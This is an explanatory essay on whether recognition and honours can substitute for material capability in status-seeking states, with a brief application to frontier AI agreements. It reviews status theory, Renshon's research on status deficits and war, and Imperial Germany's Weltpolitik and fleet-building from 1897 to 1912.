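# Whether recognition and honours can substitute for material capability in status-seeking states

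## What status, recognition and capability mean, and how substitution can be tested

Status-seeking is a state's effort to raise its rank among other states, as distinct from becoming safer or richer. Some scholars of international relations have long seen status as something to bargain with. Powerful states that want another state to do without a powerful technology can offer it a place of honour in return, such as a permanent seat on a council or the chair of a new agency. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school of international relations, called such offers "status bribes" in 1962.

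The same idea bears on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the means to train them. An agreement that left frontier AI in a few countries would ask every other signatory to stay out, and honours would be among the cheapest things to offer in exchange. They would do the job only if substitution occurs, that is, if a state gives up, or does not build, a capability it could have had because it receives recognition instead. The capability in question is material capability: the military, economic or technical means to produce outcomes, whatever others think. (To write that a state "wants" something is shorthand for what its leaders, and often its public, want.)

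### Status and its neighbours

*Status in World Politics* (Paul, Larson and Wohlforth, 2014) defines status as "collective beliefs about a given state's ranking on valued attributes", which range from wealth and coercive capabilities to culture and diplomatic clout. Most of the field has since settled on that definition or something close to it. Because status consists of what others believe, and what each of them thinks the rest believe, no state can confer it on itself. Nor can anyone determine a state's status just by comparing warships and national incomes. Paul and colleagues point out that after the Second World War, France and the Republic of China (whose government now sits in Taiwan) owed their great-power status and their vetoes in the United Nations Security Council to how the existing great powers treated them, not to their material strength. A state's status can therefore exceed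 its material capability. But status does not necessarily remove the wish for capability, as France still tested its own nuclear weapon in 1960.

Status can mean membership in a club, such as the great powers, or standing within it. Offering admission may satisfy a state that wants to join, but it does little for a member that wants to be first, as Germany's leaders did after unification in 1871. In *The Status of Status in World Politics*, a review of four recent books, MacDonald and Parent find that the agreed definition of status obscures contradictions between membership and standing.

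Markus and Ridgeway (2022), in *The Significance of Status*, distinguish status from power among people, not states. They trace power to control over positions in the organisations that produce and distribute valued resources, and describe status as inequality in esteem, honour and respect. The distinction is easy to apply to states. For example, a state that chairs a committee with nothing to allocate has esteem but no power, while a state that is the only supplier of an essential machine has power even if nobody admires it.

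Reputation and prestige are closer to status, and writers often use the three interchangeably. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, define reputation as a belief about an actor's traits or tendencies based on its past behaviour, such as that it does not back down in a crisis. Prestige is the belief that an actor has a reputation for something good. An actor has some control over both, since it can invest in them or seize them by a bold act, whereas the community grants status. Mid-century realists mostly treated prestige as a reflection of military strength. If they were right, honours without arms would be worth very little and could not substitute for material capability.

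Recognition consists of acts by which other states accept a state's claim to a rank. It usually takes the form of a status marker, something that governments read as a sign of rank. Paul and colleagues list membership of the Group of Eight, permanent membership of the Security Council, leading posts in international organisations, sports tournaments, summits and formal state visits. Markers have to be visible to work, which skews status-seekers' spending towards things other states will notice. Paul and colleagues contrast India's race with China to put a man on the moon with its frequent failure to supply rural primary schools with chalk, and they suggest that China may be building aircraft carriers because they are so expensive.

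An aircraft carrier can be a sign of rank as well as a weapon, which is why substitution might be possible. A government that wants a carrier for rank might accept a cheaper sign instead, but no sign can replace what the ship does at sea. Most governments that build carriers probably want both the rank and the capability, and outsiders have to guess how much each matters to them.

The supply of honours is also limited because status is positional. As Paul and colleagues put it, "If everyone has high status, then no one does." They accept the political scientist David Lake's point that status sometimes resembles a club good, which members can share without using it up. A new state can join the society of states without making statehood worth less to the others, and a middle power might enter the great-power club without pushing anyone out. Elite clubs nevertheless restrict entry, because new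 members dilute the status of existing ones. Dafoe and colleagues reason that any change in one actor's status changes at least one other's, though the effect may be slight in a large group. A council seat is therefore worth more to an ambitious state if it alone receives one than if sixty states are offered the same seat. The seat's value also depends on the state's reference group, the states with which it compares itself. A government that measures itself against one neighbour will look first at what that neighbour received.

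### Honours and rights

Some status markers bring rights as well as esteem. Hedley Bull, a theorist of international society quoted by Paul and colleagues, held that others recognise great powers as having special rights and duties, chiefly a right to take part in settling peace and security questions that affect the whole system. A reserved right is one that only high-ranking states are accepted as having, such as a veto or the lawful possession of nuclear weapons. An honorific role is a seat, title, host role or chair that signals rank but gives little or no control over outcomes.

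The distinction between recognition and capability is a matter of degree. A consultative seat gives its holder some capability, since it brings information and a chance to persuade. A workable test is whether the holder can obtain or block an outcome when the other members object.

Accommodation ordinarily means that established powers accept a rising state's claims to rank, rights or influence. Ward (2020), in *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations*, treats it as behaviour that signals to a status-seeking state whether its claims to "stratified rights", which attach to some ranks and not to others, are valid. On this view, a summit or state visit accommodates a state only to the extent that it signals that others accept such a claim.

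Established powers might keep a technology for themselves and invite a rising state to chair the agency that supervises it, on condition that the rising state never acquires the technology. The chair is public and carries esteem, but the condition signals that the rising state's claim to the technology is invalid. By Ward's account, this offer would be closer to denial than to accommodation, however grand the ceremony. The problem shrinks if the established powers also give up the technology, because they would no longer be withholding a right they reserve for themselves.

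Ward names three processes that lead established powers to refuse a right to a rising state. They may be anxious about their own position, the right may clash with interests unrelated to status, or they may fear that granting it would discredit ideas that support order at home and abroad. He uses the example of the United States, which refused to accept Japan's claims to equality in the decades before the Second World War. All three processes apply much more to rights than to titles, which is presumably why established powers are tempted to offer titles.

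### Two claims about recognition

One claim is that recognition placates ambitious states. If leaders care about rank and other states confer it, those states can satisfy them, often by giving up little, and a state that has received its due has less reason to build fleets or overturn existing arrangements. The standard example is Britain's response to the rise of the United States in the 1890s, when Britain accommodated American claims and the transition passed without war. The case is respectable evidence that recognition can preserve peace, but poor evidence that it can substitute for material capability, since the United States went on to build one of the largest navies in the world.

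The other claim is that denied status drives revisionism, a policy of changing the international order or its distribution of territory, rights or rank. Ward made this case in his 2017 book *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers*. Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues (2019) debated the book with him in *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table*. Ward argues that when established powers refuse a rising state's request for higher standing, on grounds that look unjust and permanent, the state's elites conclude that they have hit a glass ceiling. Hardliners then gain on moderates at home, and policy moves from distributive revisionism, which seeks a larger share of goods within the existing order, to radical revisionism, which also attacks the order's institutions and norms.

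Anne Clunan, one of the reviewers, doubts that foreign behaviour matters so much. She thinks a state's own story about its proper role matters more, and that a state can turn revisionist even if no one has refused it anything. Ward answers that if recognition did not matter, a government could simply announce that it had reached the top and be content. That seems right about status in general, but it leaves open how much any single refusal contributes to revisionism.

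Evidence that insulting a state causes trouble does not show that honouring it prevents it from arming, just as a worker who would resign over an insult will not necessarily accept a title in place of a raise. People tend to conflate the two claims.

In his reply to Wohlforth and colleagues, Ward notes that Germany set out to acquire battleships and an empire in the 1890s, almost two decades before German elites lost hope of British acceptance. Japan also began building an empire in the 1890s, well before its leaders saw the racial barrier as fixed. Ward argues that the denial of status explains why these states later turned against the international order itself, but is not needed to explain their earlier pursuit of ships and colonies. For that, it is enough that they believed the hierarchy was illegitimate and could be changed. If he is right, greater British recognition might have made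 Germany less radical without preventing it from building its fleet. Recognition would then fail to substitute for capability, even though denying it would drive revisionism.

More research covers the denial of status than substitution. Oh (2025), writing on Japan, observes that most work on rising powers stresses how their concern for status destabilises power transitions. Statistical research on status deficits (the gap between the rank a state thinks it deserves and the rank others give it) is also mainly about war. MacDonald and Parent suspect that scholars have overlooked ways status helps states cooperate and avoid conflict. Evidence of this would support the view that recognition can placate status-seeking states.

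### Which hierarchy, and whose beliefs

Any offer of honour assumes that giver and receiver have the same ranking in mind. Beaumont's *Rational Illusions* (2025) reports that scholars still disagree about which hierarchies states compete in and whose collective beliefs count, partly because nobody can observe such beliefs directly. Beaumont proposes studying the theories of status that governments and their opponents use in domestic politics instead. These theories can describe hierarchies of a state's own making, which can help a government justify its policy even if other states don't share them.

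In his British example, the government of the 2000s described itself as a leader of nuclear disarmament while it was acquiring a new nuclear weapons system. Hardly anyone abroad recognised this ranking, but it helped make the new weapons acceptable to government supporters who opposed nuclear arms. The claim to honour therefore helped the state get a capability. An honorific role could similarly help a government justify at home the programme that the role was meant to replace.

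*Novel Perspectives on Status in Global Politics* (Prys-Hansen, Bilgic and Hoffmann, 2025) also widens the range of hierarchies, with studies of states that seek standing through cooperation and respect for norms. Nepal aligns itself with human rights norms and sends peacekeepers, and Thailand has gained influence at the World Health Assembly by training a skilled delegation. Such states may be the easiest to satisfy with a respected role, but in most fields they also have the least capability to give up.

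### Five questions for a historical case

The fact that a state received an honour and stayed peaceful is weak evidence that recognition can substitute for capability. Asking the same five questions of each case, in the same order, makes it harder to mistake politeness for substitution.

1. What did the state want? The best evidence dates from before the offer, since afterwards a government has every reason to claim that it got what it came for. Dafoe and colleagues advise specifying status as what and in whose eyes. A government that wants to be a great power in London's eyes has asked for something different from one that wants to lead its region, and both differ from a government that wants to win a war.

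2. What did other states offer it? The answer may be an honorific role, a reserved right, or something material such as money, access or a security guarantee. Real bargains often mix these. If a veto came with the seat, the case says little about seats alone.

3. What capability did it forgo that it could have had? Substitution requires a real alternative: the money, skills and freedom to build the thing, and preferably a plan to do so. The point is acute for an excluded state, meaning one that has no frontier AI developer or that would have to forgo one under an agreement. A country that could not train a frontier model in any event gives up nothing by accepting a chair. Its signature may still be worth having for other reasons.

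4. How long did the bargain last? A state's resources grow, its reference group shifts, and a club admits new members who make the seat less distinguished. Dafoe and colleagues note that a formal position such as Security Council membership barely responds to short-term changes in reputation. The honour may therefore long outlive the restraint it was supposed to buy, so the thing to time is the restraint.

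5. What else explains the result? Researchers usually infer status motives from the absence of a good material explanation, a procedure that Beaumont regards as sound for flagrant cases, such as carriers left to rust at the dock, and weak for nuclear arms racing, where other motives are plausible. Both Kanti Bajpai and William Wohlforth, in the round table on Ward's book, raise the difficulty of separating status from security and welfare. Greve and Levy, who study the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–95, trace Japan's policy to economic and security threats in Korea, discontent with its place in a China-centred hierarchy, hope of Western recognition and pressure at home, all at once. The difficulty cuts both ways. A state that disarms under an ally's protection may owe its restraint to the protection and nothing to the honours that came with it, and a state that spurns an honour because it fears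 invasion tells us little about what the honour would have achieved in safer times.

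## Renshon's statistics on status and war, and his experiment with officials

Much of the evidence that states fight for status comes from leaders' remarks, which are hard to interpret. On 24 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, told the Council of Ministers that if Russia failed to protect Serbia it would have to take "second place among the Powers". The political scientist Jonathan Renshon cites this warning as evidence that Russia's leaders saw the crisis as mostly about status. In a roundtable on Renshon's 2017 book *Fighting for Status* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*), Jack Levy argues instead that they feared for their reputation for resolve and for the balance of power. He adds that Sazonov said little about status or honour in his report to the tsar the next day.

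Renshon's book combines four case studies, on Germany, Russia, Britain and Egypt, with two kinds of evidence that depend much less on interpreting speeches. These are statistics on disputes and wars going back to 1817 and a series of laboratory experiments, including one with senior officials. Neither tests whether recognition can substitute for capability, but both bear on an earlier step in the argument, which is whether states and officials who feel short of recognition act differently because of it. If they don't, they would probably have little reason to accept honours in place of weapons.

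### Embassies as a measure of recognition

Renshon (2016), in *Status Deficits and War*, measures recognition using Correlates of War data on which governments kept diplomatic missions in which capitals. The Correlates of War project is a long-running academic collection of data on states and their conflicts.

Using embassies to measure status makes sense if governments open them partly to honour the host. Choi (2021), in *Where you sit matters*, notes that scholars have long used the number of missions a state receives as a proxy for its status, and cites the contest between China and Taiwan for formal diplomatic relations as a sign that governments care about the number. But Choi also treats gathering information as one of an embassy's main functions. If a government opens a mission because it needs to know what is going on in a country, a researcher who counts that mission as a sign of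 esteem will overstate the host's status. Choi's own findings for 1970 to 2005 are mildly reassuring. Governments took cues from one another when they decided whether to cut diplomatic ties, as one would expect if missions partly reflect shared beliefs about the host.

Older studies gave a state one point for each mission it received, so an ambassador from Togo counted as much as one from the United States. Renshon wanted recognition by high-status states to count for more, but to weight the senders he had to know their status, which was the thing he was trying to measure. He avoided this circularity by using PageRank, the algorithm Google devised to rank web pages. In its standard form, every state starts with the same score and passes it on, in equal shares, to the states where it keeps missions. The computer repeats this step with the new scores until they stop changing.

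Suppose that two states host two missions each. The first hosts missions from two states that each have a score of 20, and the second hosts missions from two states that each have a score of 4. All four senders keep missions in four capitals, so each passes on a quarter of its score to each host. The first host receives 5 + 5 = 10 and the second receives 1 + 1 = 2, although the older method would have tied them. (The full algorithm also gives every state a small fixed amount.)

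In the round table, Barry O'Neill, who has written a book on honour and war, doubts that the definition of status calls for this weighting, because a plain count already adds up the views of the whole community. Renshon replies that earlier scholars probably did not think all ambassadors count equally, and just lacked a way to weight them.

Robert Trager, another contributor, points out that in the data for 1817 Bavaria ranks first and England fifth. Yet Bavaria could barely maintain its independence as Prussia rose, and it had hardly taken part in the Congress of Vienna, the peace settlement of 1814–15, where England was among the dominant powers. Trager asks whether an algorithm that uses only the pattern of ties can distinguish dense ties among the small German states from recognition by great powers.

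Renshon also holds that "status is local", so he had to identify each state's reference group. He assumed that governments concentrate their limited diplomatic resources on their peers, and applied a community-detection algorithm, which divides a network into clusters with many ties within them and few between them. This method identifies the American and Soviet camps of the Cold War reasonably well, but it does less well for 1817. It groups Prussia only with the German states, though Prussia was competing with the great powers at Vienna, and it places Austria in neither group.

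Part of the trouble is that the algorithm assigns each state to exactly one community in any year. Renshon accepts in his reply to Levy and colleagues that this is a significant problem. He writes that some of the most interesting states want to belong to a community whose members do not agree that they belong. An offer of admission would mean most to these states, so the method is weakest for the cases most relevant to whether recognition can substitute for material capability.

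### A deficit in a group of ten

Renshon defines the status deficit by a subtraction:

status deficit = power rank − community status rank

Both ranks are the state's place within its own community. Power rank is a proxy for the place the state thinks it deserves, and status rank comes from the network of missions. A score above zero means that a state receives less recognition than its capability would suggest, so the ranks have to count up from 1 for the lowest state.

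In a hypothetical community of ten states, a state that is second in capability and sixth in recognition has a power rank of 9 and a status rank of 5, counting from the bottom. Its deficit is the difference, 4.

| What happens | Place in capability | Place in recognition | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 2nd | 6th | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| The state overtakes the strongest member | 1st | 6th | 10 − 5 = 5 |
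| Other states raise it to third in recognition | 2nd | 3rd | 9 − 8 = 1 |
| The state disarms and falls to sixth in capability | 6th | 6th | 5 − 5 = 0 |

In the second row, the deficit grows although nobody has slighted the state. The last row poses a problem for studying substitution, because a state that gave up its weapons and got nothing in return would score as perfectly satisfied. The formula bases expectations on capability, so they fall when capability falls. In practice, a government that disarmed under pressure might be bitter for decades.

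Ranks also don't show how far apart states are. If the third, fourth, fifth and sixth states in the community receive almost equal recognition, a deficit of 4 may mean very little. O'Neill objects that status need not be a bare ranking, since people can defer to one another to different degrees. Renshon largely concedes this, noting that during the Cold War the gap between the first and second states was obviously much smaller than the gap between the second and third.

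### What the deficits predict

Renshon wants to explain why states start wars and militarized interstate disputes, which are threats, displays or uses of military force against another state that fall short of war. In *Status Deficits and War* he reports that larger deficits go with a significantly higher probability of starting both, and that deficits within a state's own community matter more than deficits in the world ranking. In his doctoral dissertation, *Fighting for Status* (2012), he had already reported that states with less status than their capabilities warranted were "overwhelmingly more likely" than satisfied states to initiate disputes, at almost every level of intensity.

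A status deficit may be a reason for conflict and still be a poor predictor of it, because wars are rare and their probability can still be small after a large relative increase. If a typical state had one chance in 200 of starting a war in a given year, a deficit that doubled the risk would raise it to one in 100, and 99 out of 100 dissatisfied states would start no war that year.

Trager notes that Renshon's results show no effect of status deficits on conflict before the First World War but a robust one in later periods. This is strange, because historians usually regard the earlier period as the one in which governments cared most about rank, and it includes Imperial Germany's demand for recognition, one of Renshon's leading cases. Poor measurement may explain some of this, as the Bavarian example suggests, but it is equally possible that the theory suits the twentieth century better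 than the nineteenth.

The effect of status deficits also depends on a state's size. Among small states, deficits raise the probability of both disputes and wars. Among major powers, a deficit within the community that the algorithm detects seems to have no effect on whether they start disputes. After a further analysis in which major powers compare themselves only with one another, Renshon concluded that they care about status as other states do. Kathleen Powers, the fourth reviewer, calls the results for major powers unstable. In his reply, Renshon agrees that the link between dissatisfaction and war is stronger for small states.

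Renshon also studies whom dissatisfied states attack. He finds that they choose opponents of roughly equal status that are weaker relative to themselves, while satisfied states choose opponents of lower status. He attributes this to strategy, because a state that wants to rise must beat an opponent that ranks well and that it can defeat. Trager suspects that the definition of a deficit may produce this pattern by itself. In the invented community, the state that is second in capability and sixth in recognition has nine possible opponents, of which eight are weaker and five have higher status. For a satisfied state that is fourth on both lists, six are weaker and three have higher status. If both states chose opponents at random, the dissatisfied one would still fight weaker and higher-status opponents more often.

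### Whether fighting raises status

Renshon argues that status deficits lead to conflict because fighting is an effective way to gain status. It is public and dramatic, and it gives other governments a reason to revise their view of the state that started it. In *Status Deficits and War* he finds that starting a conflict and winning one both bring substantial gains in status over the following five and ten years. Joslyn Barnhart notes in the round table that winning adds only moderately to the gain from starting a conflict. Larson, who co-edited *Status in World Politics*, points out in a review of the book that earlier statistical work described states as lashing out in frustration, whereas Renshon describes leaders as using force strategically. Renshon's own view seems to have shifted, since his 2012 dissertation named negative emotions as a key pathway.

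A government that fights or arms for strategic reasons should be interested in recognition as an easier route to rank. One that acts out of anger may not be open to such an offer, or may take it as a further insult.

Ward (2020), in *Status from fighting*, concludes that the evidence that fighting raises a state's status depends on a statistical error. Powerful states differ from weak ones both in how often they start disputes and in how their diplomatic rank changes, so researchers have to separate the effect of capability from the effect of fighting. They usually control for capability with the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines a state's shares of world population, industry and military strength in one number. Ward finds that this number does not have the straight-line relationship with changes in diplomatic rank that the common procedure assumes.

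Fitting a straight line to the relationship between capability and status can mislead. Suppose that middling powers rise quickly in status as they grow, while the strongest states have no room to rise and the weakest stay where they are. A straight line through all of them will predict too small a rise for the middling powers. If those powers also start many disputes, the unexplained part of their rise will look like a reward for fighting. When Ward allows for the curve, the apparent gain from starting disputes disappears, and the gain from winning them shrinks.

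This weakens the claim that fighting raises status. It does not directly affect the claim that status deficits precede conflict, since a state may fight for rank and fail to get it. Still, the two claims are connected in Renshon's theory. Powers remarks that if war did not raise status, it would be hard to explain why states kept acting as if it did. Ward also warns that his point applies to any analysis that uses the capability index as a control, and the study of deficits relies heavily on measures of capability.

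One answer to Powers is that leaders are wrong about what others think. Jonathan Mercer argues in *The Illusion of International Prestige* (2017) that observers seldom confer the prestige that leaders believe they have won. Leaders feel proud of their state's achievement and take that pride as evidence that others admire it. Foreigners do not share the pride and find reasons to discount the achievement. On this view, a government can fight for prestige repeatedly and receive little of it.

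Mercer's argument suggests that leaders who overrate the admiration a victory brings might also overrate the admiration a council seat brings. A title could then satisfy them even if no foreign ministry thought more highly of their country, but only until they expected deference and did not receive it.

Renshon has a more hopeful account of how beliefs spread. Barnhart asks whose opinion a status-seeker needs to change, given that Germany's leaders before 1914 cared mainly about Britain and France. Renshon answers that a few major powers can act as "belief entrepreneurs". If China, the United States, Russia, India and Brazil all began to treat France as outranking Britain, and believed that it did, other governments would probably follow in time. A few powerful states could then raise another state's rank by treating it differently, without that state having to fight.

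Renshon's statistics offer slight support for peaceful routes to status. In his reply to Levy and colleagues, he reports that membership of intergovernmental organisations was associated with a gain in status, particularly between 1961 and 2001. This is the closest his statistics come to measuring the effect of an honorific role, but the finding does not separate ordinary membership from a chair or a reserved seat. Organisations may also admit states whose standing is already rising. The result gives some reason to think that seats can raise a state's rank, but it is not evidence that a state with a seat builds fewer weapons.

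### How much of a deficit is power

Capability is half of the deficit formula, so critics have asked whether the other half, diplomatic ties, helps to explain conflict. Trager observes that a state's deficit rises automatically when its capability rises and its diplomatic ties stay the same. Power transition theory holds that war becomes likely when a challenger catches up with the dominant state, so a finding that states with deficits start more conflicts could mean only that rising states start more conflicts. Renshon names power transition theory as the most obvious competitor to his own, but Trager judges that Renshon's results do not settle whether deficits or shifts in power explain the conflicts.

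O'Neill's objection concerns Renshon's definitions. A theory of status adds nothing if status is merely another index of resources, and he thinks Renshon avoids this danger to a considerable degree. But he finds Renshon's definition of power too loose. It includes anything that helps a state influence others, which he argues blurs the line between power and status. He prefers to define power as the ability to bring about a particular event by a particular action, such as a threat or a bribe. A high-status state need not do anything to receive deference, because others think it merits deference or expect everyone else to defer. O'Neill would like researchers to find measures that reflect this difference, though he admits that this is a lot to ask.

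In his reply, Renshon accepts most of O'Neill's points about definitions and promises further work on communities, but he does not answer Trager's question about rising power. That objection is serious here because, if the deficit is mostly a sign of growing capability, a government that gives another state more recognition will reduce the measured deficit without changing the behaviour it predicts.

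The same diplomatic records also support a different account. Choi studies brokers, which are states that connect others with no direct diplomatic ties to each other. Between 1817 and 2001, being a broker raised the probability that a state would start a militarized dispute, and the marginal effect was nearly twice that of military capability. Brokers are well placed in the network, so they are probably not all slighted outsiders. A broker can still have a status deficit, so Choi's finding is compatible with Renshon's. But a state may not become more peaceful as other governments draw it further into their diplomacy.

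### Slights from below and lost standing

Renshon and most other scholars of status trace a rising state's dissatisfaction to the states above it. Lin (2021), in *Challenges from Below*, argues that they have neglected the states below it. A rising power sees itself as below the established powers and above smaller states. A provocation by a small state contradicts that self-image and gives other governments a reason to doubt the rising power's claims. Lin quotes the Chinese foreign minister Yang Jiechi, who told a regional meeting in 2010 that "China is a big country and other countries are small countries".

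To test the idea, Lin ran an automated text analysis on 8,581 documents from China's foreign ministry, dating from 1978 to 2018. Provocations by smaller states triggered about 56 per cent of China's complaints about its status, and established powers triggered the rest. Smaller states accounted for 70 per cent of the most severe complaints. They were especially prominent in the early decades of China's rise, which leads Lin to suggest that rising powers first seek deference from smaller states and later seek recognition from established powers.

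China deals with many more small states than great powers, so most of its complaints could be about small states even if an individual slight from one hurt no more. Lin's category also includes political actors such as Taiwan and Tibet, and quarrels over those concern territory and sovereignty at least as much as rank. The figures also count complaints, which are much less serious than wars.

Even so, the argument is right that established powers are limited in what they can offer. They can invite a rising state to a summit or give it a seat, but they cannot make its neighbours defer to it. Lin makes the same point about American policy, since Washington has little control over whether smaller Asian states defer to China. A council seat might even make matters worse if the new member expected more deference from its neighbours and did not get it.

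A second line of recent work examines change over time. In a later article in the *Journal of Peace Research*, Choi argues that a state may become anxious about status because its standing is deteriorating, whether or not that standing is lower than its capabilities warrant. The article measures decline as a loss of ties across several diplomatic communities. Its method lets a state belong to more than one community at once, which removes one of the defects Trager found in Renshon's procedure. Over nearly 200 years of disputes, states in this kind of decline were significantly more likely to initiate conflict.

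The result suggests that anyone who grants recognition should consider what will happen if it lapses. A state that has never had a seat may resent its exclusion less than one that had a seat and lost it. But governments tend to reduce their ties with a state that is becoming dangerous, so the loss of standing could instead be a symptom of the coming conflict.

### Officials and the Island Game

Renshon had raised a similar worry about such statistics in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015), noting that a decline in trust could affect both the likelihood of war and the number of diplomats a state receives, with status playing no part. An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher randomly chooses who will feel a threat to their status.

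Renshon ran his experiment at a Harvard laboratory in the autumn of 2010. Seventy-seven participants were fellows on an executive programme at the Harvard Kennedy School, typically senior civil servants and military officers. Many of the officers were prospective generals or admirals. Another 64 participants were adults from the Boston area, matched to the fellows as far as possible by age, sex and education. The researchers paid the Boston group five dollars for turning up but offered the fellows nothing, having been advised that so small a sum would insult them.

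Each participant wrote a short essay about work. One group imagined a situation in which they might lose status in the eyes of their peers, and described the worry. A second group imagined a situation in which they might gain status, and the third described a typical day. Afterwards, those who had written about losing status reported feeling significantly lower in status than the others did. They also valued status more than those who had described a typical day.

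Everyone then played the Island Game, which Renshon designed to measure whether people keep investing in a losing effort. A player started with control of half an island and 100 units of soldiers worth ten cents each, or $10 in total. Each turn, the player could stop and cash in the remaining units or commit up to 15 of them to an attempt to gain territory, after which the computer took its turn. Whoever captured the whole island would win $200. Renshon had weighted the game so that a player always ended a round in a worse position than at the start, and nobody won the prize. Someone who stopped at once kept the $10, while someone who committed the maximum every turn ran out of soldiers on the seventh.

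Players whose status was under threat spent more on average than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Renshon then considered how powerful the players were in ordinary life, comparing the fellows with the Boston group and using two finer scales, one for how many people a participant had managed and one for how powerful the participant felt. In the neutral group, power made no detectable difference to spending. Under threat, people with little power spent more than the average and people with a great deal of power spent less. This interaction between power and threat was highly significant on the finer scales but only moderately significant in the comparison between fellows and Boston adults.

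Renshon concludes that power protects people against the worst effects of a status threat. In his article's summary, he claims "strong evidence" that the fear of losing status impairs decisions, which is more than the main result supports. The 141 participants were split into three groups of fewer than 50, and dividing each group again by power leaves few people in each part. Renshon also did not assign power at random, so powerful people may differ from others in ways that the controls for age, education, anxiety and military service did not catch. The finding that the threat hurt people with little power is plausible and worth testing again with a larger sample.

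Applying the experiment's result to states takes several steps. The participants worried about their own standing among colleagues, whereas a minister worries about a country's. Renshon relies on social identity theory, which holds that people experience a threat to their group much as they do a threat to themselves. Ward has criticised how scholars apply that theory to states. Renshon acknowledges that if leaders feel a threat to their country less keenly than a threat to themselves, his experiment will overstate the effect. The experiment also cannot show why threatened participants spent more. They may have cared more about winning, thought less clearly, or become readier to gamble after imagining a loss.

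Powers noticed a link between the experiment and the statistics that Renshon had not drawn in his book. People with little power reacted most to a threat in the experiment, and small states did in the statistics. Renshon agreed that he had missed this. *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* had already suggested that the effect of power might explain why some rising powers, such as China, have held back from maximising their status, since leaders who feel their country's power growing may worry less about rank. If that is right, the governments most sensitive to a loss of status often have little capability to trade for recognition, while a government with a formidable programme under way may not need the reassurance.

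### Recognition as a treatment

In this research, the essay about gaining status comes closest to offering recognition, and it had very little effect. Participants who wrote it felt no higher in status, by a statistically significant margin, than those who described a typical day. That is hardly surprising, because imagining praise from colleagues is different from receiving it. In the game that followed, they also had nothing to give up except a losing gamble.

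The statistical studies have a similar gap. Renshon, Lin and Choi all examine states that have too little recognition or have lost it, and none follows a state that received recognition to see whether its ambitions shrank. By their measures, recognition would count as a success if a state accepted an honour and started no conflicts, even if it kept building missiles.

Johnson and Shreve (2023), in *Status Inconsistency in Non-Democratic Regimes and the Import of Major Weapon Systems*, study a more relevant outcome, what governments buy. They argue that a mismatch between a state's capabilities and its recognition affects the share of its arms imports made up of status symbols such as large ships, tanks and offensive aircraft, an effect that depends on the type of regime. They control for threats to each regime, which helps to separate weapons bought for status from weapons bought for safety.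 But one would still have to show that a government stops buying these weapons once it gains recognition, since pride in a new seat could just as well make it want a fleet to match.

In the introduction to *Fighting for Status* (2017), Renshon asks why states do not offer Morgenthau's "status bribes" more often, and why some states turn them down. Embassy counts are a poor guide to either question because offers that governments refused in private do not affect them. Better evidence comes from episodes in which other states granted or refused recognition to a government that had plans to arm. These episodes are too few and too different from one another for a regression to be of much use, but historians have studied several of them closely, including the one over Imperial Germany's naval plans.

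## Imperial Germany's demand for recognition, 1897–1912

In December 1897 Bernhard von Bülow, Germany's new foreign secretary, told the Reichstag, the national parliament, that his country wanted a "place in the sun". He was defending a policy that contemporaries called Weltpolitik, or world policy. Scholars who hold that denied status drives revisionism use it as their standard example, because German leaders constantly complained about Germany's rank and later led the country into a world war.

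Few people at the time could define Weltpolitik. *Buying Sovereignty* (Press, 2022) mentions a general who admitted in 1900 that he did not know what it meant, although he was supposed to pursue it. Historians have since agreed on its main themes. Germany demanded an equal place beside the leading imperial powers, above all Britain, and sought a larger fleet and more overseas territory as part of that demand. Between 1897 and 1900 it leased Kiautschou Bay in China and acquired several groups of Pacific islands, gains that the sociologist Max Weber called "absurdly modest".

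### What German leaders said they wanted

In July 1900 Kaiser Wilhelm II spoke at a banquet in Wilhelmshaven after the launch of a battleship. According to the Auckland Star's *Germany as a Sea Power* (1900), he declared that nobody could again reach a great decision about the sea without consulting Germany and its emperor. The German people had not shed blood thirty years earlier, he said, to be "thrust aside when great foreign problems are being settled". This is a fairly pure demand for recognition, since it concerns who must be consulted and leaves open what Germany would say.

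In the speech translated as *Bernhard von Bülow's "Dynamic" Foreign Policy* (1899), in which he announced a second fleet bill, Bülow had likewise complained that foreigners used to look down on Germans as arrogant noblemen look down on a humble tutor. But he also talked about Germany's growing population, booming industry and interests in all parts of the world, and told the deputies that there could be no welfare for Germany "without a strong army, without a strong fleet".

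According to the transcript, the chamber loudly applauded Bülow's refusal to let any foreign power push Germany aside, but his claim that Germany needed a strong fleet drew approval from the right and protests from the left. Talk of honour was evidently more popular than battleships, so a minister with a navy bill to pass had good reason to appeal to honour, whatever he privately wanted.

Some of the navy's aims had little to do with rank. Press describes an 1898 proposal to Berlin for German investors to buy up the Danish Caribbean island of St John. The island had about 925 inhabitants and no roads, but it had a deep natural harbour on the route to the future Panama Canal, where German warships could refuel even in wartime. In 1896, Wilhelm had concluded that Germany should trade most of its colonies to Britain for a single coaling station. Press doubts that he was serious, but a ruler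 who cared only about how his empire looked would hardly have considered it.

### The fleet as weapon and status marker

The navy laws of 1898 and 1900 provided for 19 and then 38 battleships. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Navy Office, relied on a belief common among naval strategists that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent's had an even chance of winning. Once Germany reached that ratio, Britain could attack only at great risk to its own navy, and might prefer to make concessions. Until then, Britain could destroy the German fleet.

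A fleet built only for show would not have served Tirpitz's plan, which required real fighting power. In *Germany and the Origins of the First World War* (1983), the historian David Kaiser infers from Bülow's speeches that the fleet was meant less to challenge Britain directly than to secure Germany a share when weak empires such as the Portuguese and Ottoman collapsed. That aim also required ships that could fight.

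The political scientist Michelle Murray explains the fleet as a status marker. In *The Struggle for Recognition in International Relations, with Michelle Murray* (2019), a Carnegie Council discussion of her book, she stresses that a rising state can never be sure that others will recognise it. Its leaders deal with this uncertainty by acquiring what great powers have and doing what great powers do, which around 1900 meant battleships and a sphere of influence. A fleet reassures the leaders who built it, because they can look at it and see their state as a great power. It also alarms other states, which may try to contain the newcomer.

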